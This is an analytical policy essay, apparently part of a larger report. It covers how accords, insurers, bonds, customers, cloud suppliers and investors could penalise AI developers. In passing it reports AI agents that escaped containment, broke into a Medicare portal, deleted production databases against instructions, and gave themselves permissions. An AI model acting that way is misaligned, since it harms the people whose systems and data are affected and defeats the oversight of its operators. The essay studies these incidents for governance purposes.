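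The companies could avoid most of the problem by asking Congress for a law that imposes the limit on all of them. American antitrust law generally allows competitors to lobby together, and a company that obeys a statute doesn't need its rivals' agreement. Getting the law passed would still be difficult.

### Is an agreement necessary?

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, thinks a coordinated slowdown is unnecessary because laboratories already have strong natural incentives to move at a safe pace. In the terms used above, he thinks T is no higher than R, because a developer that cuts corners will end up with an unreliable product. If he is right, each developer would hold back without a threat from the others.

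OpenAI's decision to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra, which made commercial sense, gives Zuckerberg's argument some support. But customers can't switch to a safer developer in response to failures they never hear about, and outsiders bear most of the harm from a breach like those at Hugging Face or Medicare. His argument is therefore much stronger for faults in finished products than for unsafe testing.

A different argument for acting without an agreement between countries is that Chinese laboratories rely partly on American progress. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that they are six to seven months behind American laboratories, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow the Americans closely. They learn from new American models by training on their answers and adopting methods that American companies have proved, among other ways.

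If American companies held back each new model for an extra six months, Chinese companies would have less to learn from, and the American lead might not shrink. Limits on American computing power or on automated research would reduce that lead more, but ChinaTalk doubts they would eliminate it.

These are rough estimates, and they would become less useful if Chinese laboratories stopped relying on American work. Delaying a release also doesn't delay the models that a company uses internally. But if the estimates are roughly right, the US could exercise some restraint without serious disadvantage even if China did not reciprocate, so its companies' safety rules need not wait for a treaty.

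### What happens to a company that breaks the White House accord?

The leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September. The one-page accord commits each company to internal controls on its models, a team that checks those controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems. One aim is to stop models from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways.

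The accord sets no penalty for a signatory that ignores all this. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* notes that the agreement is not legally enforceable, although Trump called it "morally binding". The accord also doesn't limit how fast the companies train or release models, so a company could comply fully and still race its rivals.

The accord's monitoring is not designed for rivals to check one another either. Each company works with its own auditor, who reports to that company's board. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the document establishes no common auditor or testing method. If Google neglected its controls, OpenAI would have no right under the accord to know, so it could not respond.

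The most realistic outside consequence is an accusation of deception. According to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, the accord states that "each of our companies are committed to doing this". If a company signed and then hired no outside evaluator, the FTC or a state attorney general might accuse it of misleading the public. The authority would still have to prove its case under existing law, and vague terms such as "robust internal controls" would help the company defend itself.

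In 2025, Jennifer Wang and colleagues examined whether 16 companies had publicly shown that they were keeping the voluntary AI commitments they had made to the White House since 2023. The average score was only about half of the maximum. Some companies may have done more than they disclosed, but outsiders couldn't have held them to their commitments without being able to check whether they were keeping them.

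The accord could still lead to firmer rules. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and the text says it may make sense to turn the steps into laws or regulations. On 4 October, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), it has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, so the report would be due around the start of February 2027. The simplest improvement would be for the companies to publish when their auditors started work, what the auditors could examine and which faults remained unfixed.

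### What happens to a country that breaks the US-China agreement?

After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington in late September, the two governments announced a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about incidents. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the next talks were due by November. China's account matches the American one on both points, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*.

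The agreement doesn't restrict what either country may train or release. The governments mainly promised to communicate, and InfoCom reported that the announcement didn't specify which incidents would count or what information each side would share. Until the governments settle that, neither can clearly accuse the other of breaking the promise.

In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the US and Chinese governments had established the dialogue but were still setting up the direct channel for warnings, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from Sputnik, a Russian state outlet. He also expected them to exchange advice on testing advanced models before release. Bessent had said earlier that future talks could cover responses to uncontrollable agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to groups outside government control, according to Yeni Şafak's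 *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*.

Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* disagreed somewhat about when a government should use the channel. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggested that an agent's unauthorised access to websites in either country might justify using it. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected it to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo's threshold would do more to prevent disasters because it would cover breaches like the one at Medicare, but Chan's may be easier to accept for two governments that distrust each other.

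A hotline also works only if both governments are willing to answer. In February 2023, after the US shot down a Chinese balloon, its defence secretary asked for a call with his Chinese counterpart, and Beijing declined. The US had no penalty for that refusal either. However, a government has its own reason to report an accident quickly, because the other side might otherwise mistake a runaway agent for a deliberate attack. This makes warnings easier to agree on than limits on training, where a country may gain by staying silent.

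Each government has to know about an incident before it can warn the other. Triolo says that both will need domestic rules requiring their main AI companies to report serious incidents, and then a shared threshold for passing those reports on. California's reporting rule would miss most of the agent incidents of 2026. Unless the US government adopts a broader federal requirement, it may have a direct line to Beijing but still depend on companies to decide whether to tell it about an incident.

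## Can insurers, customers and suppliers impose consequences?

Insurers, customers and suppliers can penalise an AI developer without a new law, because their contracts let them charge more, stop paying or stop supplying. They mostly do so when misbehaviour costs them money, and the agent incidents of 2026 cost them little. The cloud and chip companies could do the most damage to a leading developer, but they also earn a great deal from its growth.

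### How a premium can pay for a safeguard

An insurer that has to pay for a developer's accidents has a reason to prevent them. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) describes how insurers do this. They can charge riskier policyholders more, inspect policyholders, require particular safeguards, leave policyholders to pay part of each loss, or refuse to cover them. Trout works for an AI insurance company, so he has a commercial interest in the idea.

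Suppose that a developer's agents have a 2% chance each year of causing a $500 million loss. The expected cost is

0.02 × $500 million = $10 million a year.

A safeguard that costs $3 million a year would halve the chance of the insured loss. If the premium fully reflects the risk, and ignoring the insurer's own costs and profit, the premium would fall from $10 million to $5 million. After paying for the safeguard, the developer would save $2 million a year.

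If the insurer can't observe the safeguard, it charges $10 million either way, so a developer that buys the safeguard pays $13 million in all instead of $10 million. Without insurance, the developer would have bought the safeguard to protect itself. Insurance has therefore made the accident more likely, a problem economists call moral hazard.

A deductible, the part of a loss that the customer pays, restores some of the incentive. With a deductible of D, the safeguard saves the developer an average of 0.01 × D, so it is worth buying only if

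0.01 × D ≥ $3 million, or D ≥ $300 million.

The insurer would have to leave at least 60% of the loss uninsured.

| Arrangement | Yearly cost without safeguard | Yearly cost with safeguard | Does the developer buy it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full cover, premium reflects the safeguard | $10m | $8m | Yes |
| Full cover, insurer can't observe the safeguard | $10m | $13m | No |
| $100m deductible, insurer can't observe it | $10m | $12m | No |
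| $400m deductible, insurer can't observe it | $10m | $9m | Yes |
| Loss excluded, developer can pay it all | $10m | $8m | Yes, but not because of insurance |
| Loss excluded, developer has only $100m | $2m | $4m | No |

If a policy excludes a loss, the insurer charges nothing to cover it, so a developer can't lower its premium by making that loss less likely. A rich developer that expects a court to hold it liable still has a reason to be careful, but the insurer no longer gives it an additional one.

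Insurers can sometimes see clearly how careful their customers are. Trout cites a study of American drivers who drove about 30% more safely after letting their insurer monitor them in return for a possible discount. An AI developer is much harder to monitor. Trout also discusses Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who looked at how insurers had handled cybersecurity and concluded that insurers would struggle to price the risk of an individual AI company.

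Trout replies that an insurer can make a safeguard a condition of cover without knowing exactly what it is worth, as cyber insurers do when they require a second login step. This reply works well for safeguards that are easy to check, such as cutting off a test environment from the internet. Such a condition also depends on the developer needing the policy. Trout says that large business customers practically insist that developers have general liability and cyber cover, which gives insurers some power even over rich developers.

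### What insurers would cover in 2026

In January 2026 Verisk, whose standard wording many American insurers use, released forms that let insurers exclude generative AI from general liability policies. The definition, quoted in Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, covers any trained model that can create "content or responses", including code. That is broad enough to include most AI agents. By mid-2026, insurers had filed 2,369 such exclusions across 49 states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*.

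A filing allows an insurer to use an exclusion, but the insurer might choose not to. AI Central's *The coverage gap* reports that AIG told the Illinois regulator it had "no plans to implement" its exclusion. But a lawyer quoted by Insurance Journal (2026) said in July that insurers were moving very quickly to limit their exposure.

These exclusions matter less for break-ins than the numbers suggest, because general liability policies mainly cover injuries and physical damage. Cyber policies are more relevant, and some cyber insurers have added wording that confirms they cover AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026) warns that a company with $5 million of cyber cover might have only $500,000 for an AI claim.

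Insurers also tend to write cyber policies with intruders in mind. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production databases and backups of the software company PocketOS. The agent used access that the company had given it, so a policy that covers unauthorised access might not have covered the loss.

When an agent attacks another company, the victim's insurer is the most likely to pay. Stewarts' *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026), an analysis by a British law firm, finds that a typical cyber policy would cover an attack by either a person or software. The company operating the agent is less likely to be covered. The victim's premium may therefore rise while the developer's stays the same. The insurer can correct this by suing the developer to recover what it paid, and it has more money and better lawyers than most victims.

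The largest developers can't buy nearly as much cover as they might need. According to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, Munich Re's policy for errors by AI models pays up to $50 million. The head of Testudo, which sells AI insurance, said that cover worth billions "just doesn't exist on planet Earth". Anthropic also warned prospective investors in its registration statement, quoted in National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*, that the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. In 2025 OpenAI had about $300 million of cover for AI risks and was considering setting aside investors' money for the rest, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*, which cites the Financial Times.

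Small policies give little incentive to add a safeguard, because halving the 2% risk on a $50 million policy lowers a fair premium by only $500,000, far less than the safeguard costs. Trout says existing policies also almost certainly exclude failures of critical infrastructure, so they would not pay for some of the worst things an agent could do.

Insurers may influence developers more through testing than through prices. Armilla, a specialist insurer, tests a model for weaknesses before covering it and won't cover medical diagnosis or mental health uses, according to Newsmax's *Who Covers AI Business Blunders?* (2026). Some policies cover only a named model used for a stated purpose. A developer or deployer with such a policy must return to its insurer when it changes models, which gives the insurer a regular chance to ask questions.

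An insurer can also treat statements in a company's application as guarantees and refuse a claim if they turn out to be wrong, according to David Halbreich, a lawyer who represents policyholders, in Help Net Security's *When AI quietly breaks things, who pays?* (2026). This punishes false assurances, but it also gives the company a reason to tell its insurer as little as it can.

### Do insurers respond to near misses?

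Insurers may respond to an agent's escape even when they have no losses to pay for. Reuters' *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies* reports that MSIG, QBE and Beazley were reviewing their policies after the incidents of 2026, although the incidents had caused no reported damage. But changing a policy's wording mainly protects the insurer. A developer would have more reason to change its tests if the insurer demanded better containment before renewing the policy.

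Even a large loss may not raise insurance premiums much. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled millions of computers and caused between $400 million and $1.5 billion of insured losses. Early reports found no substantial increase in cyber premiums. Trout takes this as evidence that insurers had already allowed for such events. If he is right, insurers had anticipated the risk well, but the accident gave other software companies little new reason to be careful.

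An insurer could require its customers to report near misses and charge more if the near misses recur. To get honest reports, it would have to promise not to use them to refuse claims. It would also have to resist helping customers hide evidence of negligence, which is sometimes cheaper than making an accident less likely. Trout considers this temptation the worst failing of insurance as a form of regulation.

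### What the nuclear industry's pool can teach

American nuclear operators must have insurance, and they also insure one another. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* sets out the layers:

- The owner of each site buys $500 million of private insurance.
- If an accident costs more, the owners of all 95 reactors in the pool contribute up to about $158 million per reactor, or about $15 billion in total.
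- If a court finds that this may not be enough, they can owe another 5%, or about $750 million.

The Congressional Research Service (2025) notes that the second layer falls equally on all large reactors. An operator can therefore owe $158 million per reactor for another operator's accident, which gives operators a reason to care about one another's safety. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, they set up an institute to inspect each other's plants.

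A similar pool for AI would have far fewer members. If Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI had to provide $15 billion among them, each would owe $3 billion. Each would bear a fifth of any large loss, compared with about one ninety-fifth for each reactor, so they would have a much stronger reason to watch one another. But unlike most nuclear operators, they are direct rivals, so they would need an independent inspector for the same reasons that rivals testing one another's models need one.

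AI developers would also pay much higher premiums than nuclear operators. A site with one reactor pays an average of about $1.1 million a year for its $500 million of insurance, or 0.22% of the limit. After talking to insurers, Trout expects them to charge an AI developer 6% to 10% of the limit for a few hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover. For $300 million of cover, that would be $18 million to $30 million a year, three to five times the expected loss if the annual risk is 2%. He thinks insurers would refuse to cover much more than $500 million.

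This is why Trout doesn't think compulsory insurance will work unless lawmakers design it carefully. If every AI company had to buy a modest policy of around $100 million, insurers would exclude catastrophes, and the largest developers would meet the requirement through subsidiaries that insure only their parent. He would instead require only the few leading developers to have at least $2 billion of cover for specified catastrophes, and forbid them to use such subsidiaries. The developers could set up an insurer they own jointly, and if they didn't, the government could force existing insurers to create a pool.

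This plan is sensible for rare disasters, but it would do little about incidents like the Medicare breach, which caused no insured loss. The new insurer would also need to be able to raise one developer's premium without the other owners protecting that developer. Compulsory cover would not guarantee quick payment either. After Three Mile Island, insurers gave evacuated families money for living expenses almost immediately, but the last lawsuit ended in 2003, 24 years after the accident. By then the insurance pool had paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs.

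### A bond that the developer can lose

A bond differs from insurance because the developer can lose it without causing any damage. The developer deposits money before starting a risky activity and forfeits it after committing a defined breach. American coal companies have to provide bonds before they mine, and the regulator releases the bonds in stages as the companies restore the land.

An AI developer could post a bond that it would forfeit for a breach such as giving a frontier model live internet access during training. A bank or court should hold the money, since the developer would be slow to hand it over and a regulator that kept forfeited bonds would have a reason to find breaches. An embedded evaluator could certify a breach, and an arbitrator could hear any appeal. The forfeited money could go to victims or, if there were none, to a public fund.

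The bond still has to be large enough to deter misbehaviour. The developer in the earlier example gained $77 million and had a one-in-four chance of getting caught, so its bond would have to be $308 million. If disputes delay forfeiture by three years and the developer discounts the future at 10% a year, the figure rises to about $410 million. Paying the interest on the deposit to whoever wins the dispute would remove much of the benefit of delay.

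Construction contracts offer a more direct solution, the on-demand bond. A bank pays as soon as it receives an agreed document, and the parties argue afterwards. If an evaluator's certificate triggered payment, the AI developer would have to sue to get its money back, so it would want the dispute settled quickly. If the evaluator was wrong, the developer should get the money back with interest.

A bond is expensive even for a developer that never breaks the rules. If the deposit earns 4% a year and the developer could earn 10% elsewhere, a $308 million deposit costs it about $18 million a year. Large companies will therefore ask to promise to pay instead of depositing money, and regulators should refuse. American coal regulators accepted such promises, and three of the largest producers had over $2 billion of them outstanding when they went bankrupt in 2015 and 2016.

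### When customers walk away

A customer can suspend an AI service on the day it learns of a problem. But a single customer rarely matters much to a large developer, and the known cases since 2025 suggest that publicity often puts more pressure on the developer than the lost business does.

In July 2025 a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, an American investor, though he had told it not to change anything. Lemkin described this on social media, and within days Replit's chief executive had apologised and begun separating customers' test databases from their live ones. This lasting change to the product came faster than any regulator could have managed, and Lemkin's large audience probably helped.

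Governments are bigger customers, but they can be inconsistent. On 8 July 2025, Grok praised Hitler in posts on X. Wired reported that the General Services Administration, which negotiates contracts for US federal agencies, then dropped a planned deal with xAI. Six days after the posts, the Defense Department announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million. On 25 September, the General Services Administration announced its own deal, at 42 cents per agency. xAI had changed Grok's instructions in July, but it is hard to see how losing the first deal added to the pressure to do so, since another part of the government was buying.

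The longest known suspension arose from a dispute over a developer's usage restrictions, not from AI misbehaviour. In February 2026 Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demand to lift its restrictions on using its model Claude for fully autonomous lethal weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon banned the company, and the ban was still in place in late September, when a court declined to overturn it, according to AFP's *US court refuses to overturn Pentagon ban on Anthropic* (2026). The case shows that a government buyer can keep up a costly penalty for months. But the Pentagon was trying to remove a developer's restrictions, so a company that depends on government contracts may find it harder to keep its own safety rules.

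Customers also gain little from switching to another developer if its agents have escaped too, and a business that has built its work around agents can't easily stop using them. The business can still keep the service but remove an agent's access to sensitive systems, which is easier than leaving and directly reduces the danger.

Contract terms usually help a customer more than a threat to leave. After the Medicare breach, the responsible Australian minister asked for the portal's data to be moved to a better-protected site, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. No Australian law had required OpenAI to report the breach by a deadline. Without waiting for parliament, a government that buys from a developer can set a deadline in the contract, name the office that must receive the notice, and withhold payment if the notice is late. However, the term protects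 only that customer.

### Cut-offs by cloud and chip suppliers

A cloud company can stop a model running on its servers within minutes. A chip maker can only slow the developer's growth, because the chips it has already sold will keep working.

A large cloud company will sometimes act against an important customer, as Microsoft did in 2025. On 6 August the Guardian and its partners reported that an Israeli military intelligence unit was using Microsoft's cloud to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. Microsoft investigated and, 50 days after the report, disabled some of the unit's cloud and AI services. The case involved misuse by a customer rather than AI misbehaviour, but a supplier could respond to AI misbehaviour in the same way. A cut-off has less effect if the customer can switch suppliers, and the unit reportedly planned to move the data to Amazon.

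App stores are harder to replace. Apple removed the social network Parler in January 2021 for failing to control violent posts and let it back in May, after Parler tightened moderation in its iPhone app. In January 2026, during the dispute over Grok's sexualised images, three US senators asked Apple and Google to remove X and Grok. Neither company had publicly done so when X restricted the image feature a few days later.

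Suppliers have strong reasons not to cut off a leading AI developer. In October 2025 Microsoft owned about 27% of OpenAI, which had just agreed to buy $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Amazon and Google both rent computing power to Anthropic and own part of it. A cut-off would reduce these suppliers' revenue and the value of their stakes in the developer, and it would disrupt thousands of businesses that had done nothing wrong.

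A supplier that owns part of an AI developer may learn about problems that an ordinary supplier wouldn't, and it stands to lose a lot if an accident ruins the developer. This gives it a reason to press for better safeguards in private, but much less reason to impose a public penalty. Governments could deal with this conflict of interest by taking the decision away from the supplier, for example by letting a court or regulator order a cloud company to suspend a particular training run.

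### Will investors punish a developer?

Investors can penalise misbehaviour by paying less for a developer's shares, which makes its next data centre more expensive to fund. They showed little sign of doing this in 2026. Anthropic disclosed in its registration statement that models had got round network restrictions and given themselves permissions, yet according to Bloomberg Law, investors had reportedly ordered six times as many shares as were available.

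Investors may have judged the risk correctly from their own point of view. A share price reflects what an accident is likely to cost the company, not what it costs the victims. If a breach costs outsiders $100 million but the developer expects to pay only $5 million of it, investors have reason to worry about only the $5 million. Investor pressure therefore gets stronger when courts and regulators make developers pay for more of the harm they cause.

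A developer that sells shares to the public must also disclose more about its risks. Under US securities law, investors can sue a company over a seriously misleading registration statement, even if the company didn't intend to deceive them. A developer that left a major agent incident out of its statement would risk a lawsuit from investors who had lost a lot of money and could afford good lawyers. But the duty is to inform investors, so a developer can meet it by describing a danger accurately without reducing it.
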